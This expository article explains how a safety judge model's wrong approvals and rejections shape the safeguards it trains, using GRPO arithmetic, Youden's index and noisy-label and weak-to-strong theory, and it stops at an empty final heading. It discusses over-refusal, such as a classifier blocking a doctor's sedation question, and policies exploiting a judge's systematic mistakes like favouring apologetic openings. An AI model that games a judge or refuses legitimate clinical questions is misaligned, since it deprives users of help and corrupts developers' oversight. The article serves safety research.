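# When a judge model's mistakes train the safeguards it supervises

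## How a judge's verdicts train a safeguard, and how verdicts go wrong

A judge model is a language model that decides whether another system's response is acceptable. AI developers use judges to train safeguards, the parts of an AI system that prevent harm. A safeguard can be a chatbot's habits of refusing and answering, or a separate classifier that blocks dangerous text. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) argues that human labels for this work are expensive and become outdated when the safety rules change. A judge can grade every response that a model produces in training, but it makes mistakes, and the safeguard learns from those too.

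An intensive-care doctor might ask which infusion rates of fentanyl and midazolam, two drugs that hospitals use for sedation, depress a patient's breathing, and how staff can prevent it. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small safeguard classifier, blocked this question as harmful. It blocked 74 of the 1,000 harmless clinical questions in the test. The test used the classifier only to filter incoming questions, so no model learned from the error. But developers also use classifiers of this kind to produce training rewards, and a model trained on those rewards could learn from the same error.

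In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on a reward built from three yes-or-no verdicts: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The chatbot gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a further amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. If both amounts are 1 and we ignore a small term for formatting, a careful answer to the doctor's question earns 2 and a refusal earns 0 when the judge correctly labels the question harmless. If the judge wrongly labels it harmful, the two rewards swap. The next version of the chatbot is then slightly more likely to refuse the doctor, and probably also a nurse who asks something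 similar about morphine.

### Three routes from verdict to update

The simplest way to use a verdict is as a label for fine-tuning, in which a model trains on examples until its outputs match them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a safeguard classifier trained this way on more than 1.19 million examples. Several Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled examples, and their votes scored above 0.9 on F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) against a set labelled by people. Fine-tuning minimises −log *p*(label | text), averaged over the examples. The formula makes no allowance for doubtful labels, and a wrong label has the most effect when the classifier is confident of the right answer, because *p*(label | text) is then smallest.

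Developers can also fine-tune a chatbot only on those of its own responses that the judge approved, a method called rejection sampling. The chatbot then learns to imitate any bad responses the judge approved by mistake. Rejecting a good response is less harmful, because it only leaves that response out of the training data.

A judge's verdicts can also train a chatbot through preference pairs, in which the judge compares two responses to one request and picks the better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Other methods, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, first train a reward model to predict the preferences and then use it to train the chatbot. A wrong verdict swaps the pair, so training favours the worse response. Human graders make such mistakes too. Some of the annotators working for Mu and colleagues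 favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to a user in another country. A reward model trained on such pairs can lead the chatbot to favour those replies for users everywhere.

The remaining route uses the verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained (the policy) produces responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Mu and colleagues chose this route partly because detail in the written rules can get lost when a reward model stands in between. They broke the rules into small propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A grader model estimated the probability that each was true, and the total reward was

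$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature computed from the grader's probabilities and $w_i$ its weight. A mistake about one proposition therefore moves the reward by an amount that depends on the weights attached to it.

The routes also differ in which version of the model writes the responses that the judge grades. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, distinguishes offline methods, which use responses from the model as it was before training, from online methods, which use responses from the model as it currently is. DPO in its usual form is offline, so the set of judge mistakes it trains on stops changing once the judge has graded the pairs. Reinforcement learning is online, so each update changes what the model writes and therefore what the judge grades next. A type of response that fools the judge can then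 become more common from one step to the next. Developers still have good reason to accept this risk, because in the paper's comparison on mathematics, online sampling clearly beat offline sampling late in training.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into an update

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used for most open reasoning models and most of the experiments on judges' mistakes. Its main idea is to score each answer relative to other answers to the same question. In the example round below, the judge has wrongly labelled the doctor's question harmful.

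1. Sample. The policy writes a group of responses to the same request. *DeepSeekMath* used 64; take eight, of which six answer the doctor and two refuse.
2. Score. The judge gives each refusal a 1 and each answer a 0.
3. Subtract the group mean. The mean is 0.25, which leaves +0.75 for a refusal and −0.25 for an answer.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, here 0.433. A refusal ends with +1.73 and an answer with −0.58. These numbers are the responses' advantages.
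5. Update. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for response *i*, $A_i$ its advantage, *m* the group's mean reward and *s* the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

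Two properties of this formula matter for mistakes. The first is that a group whose members all get the same reward has no spread, so its advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Suppose training continues until the policy refuses the doctor eight times out of eight. All eight refusals score 1, and learning on this question stops. Replacing the judge with a perfect one would change all eight scores to 0, which still gives no spread to learn from. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally, in a simplified model of GRPO, that a policy that never produces a correct response to a prompt can't learn one from rewards alone. In practice, the penalty for drift or training on neighbouring questions may bring some answers back, but correcting the verdict won't do so by itself.

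The other property comes from the division, which gives a lone wrong approval in a group of rejected responses a far stronger push than the same mistake gets in a mixed group. If the judge approves four responses out of eight, each approved response gets an advantage of 1.00, but if it approves only one, that response gets 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions with little variation in correctness. Some variants of GRPO drop the division, but they learn less from hard questions that the policy only occasionally gets right.

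### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

A wrong approval rewards a response the judge should have rejected, and a wrong rejection penalises one it should have approved. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, includes an example of a wrong approval. A user asks a chatbot to translate a French sentence that praises smoking and dismisses warnings about its dangers as scaremongering, and the chatbot translates it faithfully. One judge, YuFeng-XGuard, marked the response safe, but the benchmark labelled it unsafe, as did another judge, MD-Judge. A reader may well side with YuFeng-XGuard, since translating a claim isn't endorsing it. Verdicts are right or wrong only relative to a set of rules, and safety rules, unlike those of arithmetic, leave room for argument.

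When a chatbot is learning when to refuse, a judge's wrong approvals and wrong rejections can each make it either too lax or too strict, depending on the request.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong approval** | Judge rewards a harmful answer: safeguard becomes too lax | Judge rewards a needless refusal: safeguard becomes too strict |
| **Wrong rejection** | Judge penalises a proper refusal: safeguard becomes too lax | Judge penalises a good answer: safeguard becomes too strict |

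The table covers only the choice between refusing and answering, but an answer to an innocent question can itself be dangerous. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 mg of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has impaired kidneys or takes the blood thinner warfarin. A judge that approves the dose without checking whether it is safe for the patient makes the safeguard laxer, even though the request was harmless.

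A separate classifier is a simpler case because the judge labels the text rather than the classifier's behaviour. The classifier learns to allow the kinds of harmful text that the judge passes and to block the kinds of harmless text that the judge flags.

Papers usually call a wrong approval a false positive and a wrong rejection a false negative. Much of the safety literature uses "positive" to mean "harmful", which swaps the two. Li and colleagues, for example, count the 74 blocked clinical questions as false positives, which are wrong rejections in the terms used here.

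### Accuracy and Youden's index

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 responses, of which 800 are truly good and 200 truly bad.

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good responses** | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| **Bad responses** | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| **Total** | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The judge is right 860 times, an accuracy of 86%. That sounds decent until one notices that a judge which approves everything would score 80%. Youden's index, written *J*, corrects for this. It is the share of good responses that the judge approves minus the share of bad responses that it approves:

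$$J = \frac{720}{800} - \frac{60}{200} = 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$$

A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, while a judge that approves everything or tosses a coin has a *J* of 0. A negative *J* means the judge approves bad responses at a higher rate than good ones. If approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, a good response in this table earns 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.3, so *J* is also the gap between their average rewards. In the theory of random mistakes, the sign of *J* determines whether training improves the policy.

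Accuracy changes with the mix of responses even when the judge stays the same. Suppose the policy improves until 950 of its 1,000 responses are good, while the judge still approves 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. *J* is still 0.6, and accuracy rises slightly to 89%. But the judge now rejects 95 good responses and 35 bad ones, so 73% of its rejections are wrong, up from 36%.

*J* has limitations too. It treats an extra percentage point of wrong approvals as no worse than an extra point of wrong rejections, but in safety the two errors have different consequences. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) argue that a missed attack can expose the whole system, while a blocked harmless request mostly reduces usability. They therefore cap the share of attacks that get through and, within that cap, pass as many harmless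 requests as possible. A developer with a 5% cap could not use the judge in the table, which approves 30% of bad responses.

An overall *J* can also hide a topic on which the judge does harm. If all 80 wrong rejections fall on medical questions, and 100 of the 800 good responses are medical, the judge approves only 20% of good medical responses. If its wrong approvals are spread evenly, it also approves 30% of bad medical responses. *J* is then −0.1 on medical questions and 0.7 on everything else, while the overall *J* is still 0.6.

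### What a mistake depends on

Much of the disagreement about judges' mistakes is therefore about what makes a mistake more or less likely. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random mistakes from systematic ones. The chance of a random mistake depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad, as if the judge reached the right verdict and then sometimes flipped it. Its rate stays constant throughout training. The chance of a systematic mistake also depends on some other feature of the request or response, so its rate can change as the policy learns to produce or avoid that feature.

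Some systematic mistakes depend on the request. The block on the doctor's question is an example, if the mention of sedatives and stopped breathing triggered it. Khosravi and colleagues found that medication classifiers, after ordinary fine-tuning, flagged safe prescriptions just because the patient's record listed a chronic condition or several drugs. Chatbots can make the same kind of mistake. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives "How do I kill a Python process?" as an example of a harmless prompt whose wording can trigger a refusal. A policy can't change the request it receives, but it can learn which response is rewarded on requests of that type. Because the judge errs the same way each time, more examples don't cancel the error.

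Other mistakes depend on the response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, cites a 2025 result by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. The policy controls its opening words, and a systematic wrong approval is exploitable when the policy can trigger it by changing its response. Wrong rejections that depend on the response are less worrying, because the reward favours dropping whatever triggers them, such as a certain format.

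A judge may also share mistakes with the model it trains. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, treat wrong labels that match the trained model's own errors as a separate problem, since the methods that correct for random mistakes failed on them. This problem could arise in Qwen3Guard, a Qwen model trained on labels that other Qwen models voted on. The Qwen Team split its data in two and used models trained on one half to relabel the other, which guards against a model memorising its own labels. But a blind spot common to the whole Qwen family would affect the labels in both halves. The report's F1 score can't show whether such a blind spot exists, because it averages over all topics and the blind spot would barely change it.

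Finally, an unchanged judge can make different mistakes as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may no longer be adequate for the current policy, and its iterative version of GRPO keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge's ability to catch bad responses without an answer key fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger. They measured this outside reinforcement learning, so the result suggests what may happen during training but doesn't demonstrate it.

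These categories overlap. A judge might reject sedation questions because of their wording, share that tendency with the chatbot it trains, and make more errors as the chatbot's answers become more technical.

### Three views of what training does to a mistake

A mistake is self-correcting if its effect on the safeguard shrinks as training continues, persisting if the effect remains but stays bounded, and compounding if the effect grows. The classification depends only on the safeguard's behaviour, not on how often the judge makes the mistake. A judge can keep making the same mistake at the same rate while its effect fades, and a rare mistake can eventually determine most of what the safeguard does.

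One view is that mistakes average out, because wrong verdicts point in scattered directions while right ones point the same way, so with enough examples the right ones outweigh the wrong. Rad and colleagues defend a version of this for reinforcement learning, in which random mistakes slow training without changing where it ends, as long as *J* is above zero. A second view is that repeated training entrenches mistakes, because a model that learns wrong labels then supplies or selects the labels for the next round. A third is that training steers a policy toward the judge's mistakes. Reinforcement learning increases whatever the judge approves, including what it approves wrongly, so a policy that happens on an exploitable mistake will use it more and more. Egashira and colleagues produced this effect on arithmetic problems, where an answer key showed exactly when the judge was wrong.

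## The case that mistakes average out in labelled data

The optimistic view is that a judge's mistakes average out, because a judge that labels training data for a classifier usually labels many texts of each kind. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 30% of clearly harmful texts, at random. In any large batch of similar harmful texts, about 70% will be labelled "block". A classifier that learns the most common label for texts of that kind will block all of them, so it will be more accurate than the judge on these texts.

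Mistakes can average out over a fairly small number of texts. If the mistakes are independent, the majority label among 11 such texts is wrong 7.8% of the time, and among 101 it is wrong less than once in 10,000. Training sets as large as Qwen3Guard's probably have enough labels on common topics for this.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) traces the theory to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who in 1988 studied learners whose labels each flip independently with a fixed probability below one half. In that model, any set of rules learnable from clean labels is also learnable from noisy ones, given more data. Natarajan and colleagues extended the analysis to labels with two different error rates, one for each true class. Analysing judge models requires this version, because they rarely make wrong approvals and wrong rejections at the same rate.

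### How random mistakes move the cut-off

Let *g*(*x*) be the chance that a text *x* truly deserves approval. It is close to 0 or 1 for clear cases and in between for borderline ones, such as a question about picking locks that careful people would judge differently under the same rules.

The label on *x* can come out as "approve" in two ways. The text may deserve approval and the judge may recognise this, which has probability TPR(*x*) × *g*(*x*), where TPR(*x*) is the share of good texts like *x* that the judge approves. Or the text may not deserve approval and the judge may approve it anyway, which has probability FPR(*x*) × (1 − *g*(*x*)), where FPR(*x*) is the share of bad texts like *x* that it approves. Adding the two gives the chance of an "approve" label, *g*′(*x*):

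$$g'(x) = \text{TPR}(x)\,g(x) + \text{FPR}(x)\,(1 - g(x)) = \text{FPR}(x) + J(x)\,g(x)$$

Here *J*(*x*) is TPR(*x*) − FPR(*x*), Youden's index for texts like *x*. Fine-tuning on the judge's labels pushes the classifier's output towards *g*′, the chance that the judge would approve, but the developer wants *g*.

If the judge's mistakes are random, both rates are constant and *g*′ is a straight line in *g*. As long as *J* is above 0, the line slopes upwards, so a text that deserves approval more also gets a higher *g*′ and the mistakes don't change the ranking of texts.

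The judge's mistakes do move the cut-off between approving and blocking. If the judge from the earlier table, which approves 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, has the same rates on the texts here, then *g*′ = 0.3 + 0.6*g*. A developer who wants to approve whatever is more likely good than bad needs a cut-off at *g* = 0.5, which corresponds to *g*′ = 0.6. But a classifier normally approves when its output is above 0.5, and *g*′ is above 0.5 whenever *g* is above one third.

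| True chance of deserving approval (*g*) | Chance of an "approve" label (*g*′) | Decision with the cut at 0.5 | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | Block | Block |
| 0.35 | 0.51 | Approve | Block |
| 0.45 | 0.57 | Approve | Block |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | Approve | Approve |

The classifier is too lax on texts with *g* between one third and one half. A judge with a higher error rate on good texts than on bad ones makes it too strict. For example, if the judge approves 70% of good texts and 10% of bad ones, *J* is still 0.6, but a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 approves only texts with *g* above two thirds. More data won't help in either case, because it only makes the classifier's estimate of *g*′ more precise. A developer who knows the two error rates can compute the right cut-off or reweight the training loss.

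The shift hardly matters for clear cases. With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, *g*′ is 0.3 for a text that is certainly bad and 0.9 for one that is certainly good, so both fall on the correct side of 0.5. The damage therefore depends on how many borderline texts the safeguard receives, and in safety there may be many.

Learning also takes more labels when *J* is low. Natarajan and colleagues prove an error bound for one of their corrected losses in which the term for the classifier's complexity is proportional to 1/*J*. That term typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so if *J* is halved, keeping the term the same size takes about four times as many labels.

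### When the error rate depends on the text

Real judges are more accurate on some topics than others, but their mistakes can still average out. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove that the best possible classifier can be the same as with clean labels even when the chance of a wrong label varies from text to text. This holds if, for each text, wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally likely and that chance is below one half. A judge could be wrong 5% of the time on cooking and 40% on chemistry, and a flexible enough classifier with enough data would still learn the right decision on both.

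They also tested how well ordinary methods work with finite data. They flipped training labels on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, more often for digits that were hard to tell apart. When 30% of the labels were wrong, a standard linear classifier still got 94% of the test images right. When 45% were wrong, it got only 69% right, while a method suited to this kind of noise got 81%.

The guarantee applies only to a cut-off of one half, which is rarely what a safety team wants. To keep missed attacks rare, a developer might approve a text only if it is at least 90% likely to be fine. Suppose the judge errs 5% of the time on everyday topics and 30% of the time on a hard one, equally in both directions. On everyday topics, a text with *g* = 0.9 has a *g*′ of 0.86. On the hard topic, it has a *g*′ of 0.66, and even a text that is certainly harmless reaches only 0.70. No single cut-off works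 for both, although the judge is right most of the time on each. With a cut-off of 0.86, the safeguard blocks everything on the hard topic. With a cut-off of 0.66, it approves everyday texts that have only a 68% chance of being fine.

The ranking can also change. With the same error rates, a hard-topic text with *g* = 0.9 scores 0.66, below an everyday text with *g* = 0.7, which scores 0.68. Menon and colleagues show that the ranking stays the same if, roughly, the judge errs most on borderline texts and progressively less on clearer ones. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotators. It is less convincing for model judges, since Llama-Guard-3-1B blocked the doctor's question about sedatives, which was not borderline by any medical standard.

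### A topic on which the judge is usually wrong

All of this assumes the judge is right more often than not on every kind of text. Suppose 500 of 10,000 harmless requests concern one topic, such as sedation in intensive care, and the judge wrongly rejects 80% of those and 2% of the rest. A classifier that learns the majority label for each group will reject requests on that topic and accept the others.

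| | Requests | Wrong labels from the judge | Errors by the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The one topic** | 500 | 400 (80%) | 500 (100%) |
| **Everything else** | 9,500 | 190 (2%) | 0 (0%) |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 590 (5.9%) | 500 (5.0%) |

A developer who compares only total mistakes will conclude that the classifier improved on its judge. But the classifier is worse for doctors who ask about sedation, since the judge at least let through one in five of their questions. Averaging removed the judge's 190 scattered mistakes, but it also removed the 100 correct labels on sedation, because most labels on that topic were wrong.

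The outcome depends sharply on whether the judge's error rate on the topic is above or below one half. At 40%, the classifier would correct all 200 wrong labels on the topic and make no errors. Real classifiers change less abruptly, but in the same direction. *J* doesn't show which side of one half the error rate is on. Suppose the judge also approves 5% of the harmful requests about sedation. Its *J* on the topic is then 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, which is positive, so its labels carry some information about which requests are harmful. But *g*′ never rises above 0.20 on the topic, so a classifier with its cut-off at 0.5 blocks everything. To recover the information, the developer would need a separate cut-off for sedation, at about 0.125, and would first have to know that the topic needs one.

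The result also depends on whether the classifier can distinguish sedation questions from other requests. If it couldn't, only 5.9% of the labels in the combined group would be wrong, and it would approve every request. It would correct the judge's mistake because it couldn't treat sedation questions differently, but it would presumably also miss real differences between requests, so using a cruder classifier is not a general remedy. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reaches a similar general conclusion, that the effect of wrong labels depends on how they are spread over the features the learner uses.

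In general, even a cleverer algorithm can't spot concentrated mistakes from the labels alone. Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when the error rate may depend on both the text and its true label, the worst-case error of any method is at least a constant times the average rate of wrong labels. Fitting the labels as well as possible already achieves the best bound of this kind. To do better, a developer needs some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. For example, a judge that always rejects sedation questions produces the same labels as a perfect judge whose rules forbid them, so a developer can't tell from the data whether the rejections are mistakes.

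### Students that outperform their teachers

The argument so far assumes that the classifier learns only from the judge's labels. In practice, developers start from a pretrained language model, which may already be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This is another argument for the optimistic view, since the labels may only need to point the model towards a distinction it has already learned.

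*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of this idea, run at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family that are now old. The researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. Each experiment had three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on true labels, and let it label a fresh set of examples.
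2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels, to see how well it could have done.

They reported the share of the gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy from step 3. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover nothing.

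Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Results were weakest on the task most like a safety judge's work, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on that task, and almost never more than 20%.

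The students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must also have copied some of the mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training, then began to fall well before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but the experimenters could identify that point only by using the true labels.

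More labels bring a classifier closer to the truth when the labelling mistakes are random, but a model teacher's mistakes are mostly systematic, which weakens the argument that they average out. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that just fits its teacher's labels should end up imitating the teacher perfectly, including its mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. An extra training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions reduced the copying further. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. But this method trains the model partly on its own labels, which carries other risks.

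### Why a student corrects some mistakes and copies others

If the teacher always gives a text the same label, asking it again doesn't average out its mistakes. Mistakes can only average out across different texts that the student treats alike. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) built a theory on this observation in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They call a label from a model or a simple rule a pseudolabel, and they use "pseudolabel correction" to describe what happens when the student ends up more accurate than the labels it trained on.

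The argument starts with texts that share one true label, such as harmless requests. The teacher labels most of them correctly and some wrongly. Each text has neighbours, for example its paraphrases, and the student gives most texts the same label as most of their neighbours. The crucial assumption, which Lang and colleagues call expansion, is that correctly labelled texts have plenty of wrongly labelled neighbours. If a sizeable group makes up some share of the correctly labelled texts, its neighbours must make up at least *c* times that share of the wrongly labelled ones.

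Suppose *c* is 0.9 and, in the simplest case, the student always treats neighbours alike. If it is right on 95% of the correctly labelled texts, their neighbours include at least 0.9 × 95%, or about 86%, of the wrongly labelled ones, so the student must be right on those too. To copy the teacher's mistakes there, it would also have to get the correctly labelled neighbours wrong, and it would then fit the training labels worse. A student therefore corrects its teacher when it can't copy the teacher's mistakes without adding mistakes on correctly labelled texts.

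In practice nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the theorem uses the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher, which anyone can measure. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and under some further conditions, it becomes

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement with teacher} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where *α* is the teacher's error rate. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of texts and the student disagrees with it on 10%, then a *c* of 0.9 guarantees that the student errs on at most 6.5%. With a *c* of 0.4 the bound is 14%, which guarantees no improvement. The break-even point in this example is a *c* of two thirds.

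Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews, with a deliberately crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that took sentence embeddings as input, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained model produces to represent a text's meaning.

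| | Estimated *c* | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative reviews** | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| **Positive reviews** | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made slightly more mistakes than the teacher on positive ones, as the estimates of *c* suggest. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. It also did far better than guessing on reviews that the teacher had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

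A student that saw only which words a review contains would have learned nothing beyond the rule. It can match the teacher's labels perfectly, mistakes included, by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. Using other words would not improve the match. Simple, regular mistakes are the easiest to copy because one short rule reproduces all of them while barely worsening the fit to the other labels. Irregular mistakes need something closer to a separate exception for each text. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues found in initial experiments that students improved more on their teachers when the teachers' errors were harder to imitate.

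This result is worrying for safeguards because some of the known mistakes are very regular. The medication classifiers tend to flag prescriptions for chronically ill patients, a pattern about as simple as the rule about "horrible". Expansion is also likely to be low, because paraphrases of the doctor's question would still mention sedatives and depressed breathing. A judge that reacts to those topics would get most of the paraphrases wrong too, leaving the student few correctly labelled neighbours to learn from. The student is much more likely to correct a mistake that depends on an accident of wording, because most paraphrases would get the right label. These predictions about safeguards are inferred from the theory, which Lang and colleagues tested only on film reviews.

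### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work, mostly in simplified mathematical models, distinguishes correctable from uncorrectable mistakes more precisely. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it comes close to the teacher's average prediction, which smooths out the teacher's random variation but keeps any bias present in the average. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same split in linear regression. The student filters out much of the teacher's noise, but features that the teacher lacks limit what the student can achieve, and matching the teacher even causes the student to discard things it could otherwise have learned.

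A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how good a student it will produce. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but one produces a student with an error of 3 and the other a student with an error of 6. Suppose a teacher's error has a large part of size 4 and a small part of size 1, and the student's own limitations add 2 whatever the teacher does. The student ends with an error of 3 if it can represent only the small part, and 6 if it can represent only the large part. In a simulated set of teachers with structured errors, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no structure.

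Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which teacher is better for the student. They construct two situations that look identical without true labels, but the better teacher is different in each. All their results are for linear students and squared error. If something similar holds for language models, a developer who picks the judge with the best benchmark score could end up with the worse safeguard.

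A student model that can represent its teacher's mistakes doesn't always learn them, though. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) analyses a stylised model in which the teacher's labels are barely better than coin flips and the student could imitate them perfectly. Given enough of these labels, the student's accuracy still approaches 100%, because the true distinction stands out more strongly in its features than in the teacher's. With too few labels, it does no better than guessing. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a type of simple neural network in which the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. It also identifies conditions under which the student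 doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

These results are the most favourable to the optimistic view. They suggest that a strong pretrained model might avoid learning even a systematic mistake if it already represents the right distinction clearly. This may depend on when training stops. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed small image-style networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. Burns and colleagues saw the same early improvement and later decline in language models.

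The difference between the two models also matters. A student that scores 60% by itself can reach 75% after training on a teacher that scores only 70%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) explains this by complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has learned things the other hasn't. Across 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks, the gain was linked to this complementarity as well as to the teacher's accuracy. A judge and a safeguard built from the same base model would therefore be able to correct fewer of each other's mistakes.

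The closest test of mistakes that concentrate on one group comes from image recognition. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, used datasets in which a misleading feature usually goes with the right answer. In one, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a teacher can learn to rely on the background and mislabel the few birds that are out of place. The students were pretrained vision models with a newly trained final layer. When the rare group, such as the out-of-place birds, was equally rare in the teacher's training data and in the images the teacher labelled for the student, the students beat their teachers on all four datasets. So a strong student can partly correct a systematic mistake too.

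The gain shrank as the two proportions moved apart. In the theory behind the experiments, when teacher and student represent the groups very differently, the student's extra error grows with

$$(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

where *η*ℓ is the rare group's share of the teacher's training data and *η*u its share of the images that the teacher labels for the student. If the groups are far enough apart, the student can do worse than the teacher even with unlimited data. The experiments confirmed a surprising consequence. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, giving the student a more balanced set of images made the gain smaller, because more of the images then came from the group on which the teacher was unreliable.

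Safety teams could easily run into this. A developer who notices that a safeguard blocks too many medical questions might collect thousands more and have the same judge label them. If what happened with the images also happens with text, training on those labels would make the safeguard worse at medical questions unless someone corrected the judge first.

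## The case that random mistakes only slow reinforcement learning

A classifier learns the most common label for each kind of text, so the judge must be right more often than wrong. Reinforcement learning requires less of the judge, because the policy improves as long as good responses receive more reward than bad ones on average, even if the judge rejects most of both. This fact underlies Rad and colleagues' theory that random mistakes slow training without changing where it ends.

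### Why the push towards good responses depends on *J*

For a single request, let *b* be the share of the policy's responses that are bad. The judge gives 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. It makes only random mistakes, approving good responses at the rate TPR and bad ones at the rate FPR. If the group of responses is large, the average GRPO advantages follow in four steps.

1. Find the mean reward. Good responses earn TPR on average and bad ones earn FPR, so *m* = (1 − *b*) TPR + *b* FPR, which simplifies to TPR − *Jb*.
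2. Find the spread. A reward that is 1 with probability *m* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation *s* of √(*m*(1 − *m*)).
3. Subtract the mean and divide by the spread. The average advantage is (TPR − *m*)/*s* = *Jb*/*s* for a good response and (FPR − *m*)/*s* = −*J*(1 − *b*)/*s* for a bad one.
4. Take the difference between the two:

$$\text{average advantage of good} - \text{average advantage of bad} = \frac{J}{s}$$

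Suppose the judge approves 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, and half the responses are bad. Then *m* is 0.6, *s* is 0.49 and the gap is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.49 = 1.22. With a perfect judge, *m* and *s* are both 0.5 and the gap is 2, so the policy learns about 61% as fast with the imperfect judge as with a perfect one.

Subtracting the group mean also cancels out a judge's general strictness. Suppose a judge approves 20% of good answers to a sedation question and 5% of bad ones, the same rates that led the earlier classifier to block everything. Most good answers get a 0, but the judge approves them four times as often as bad ones, so a chatbot trained by GRPO still improves, though slowly.

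### The law of motion

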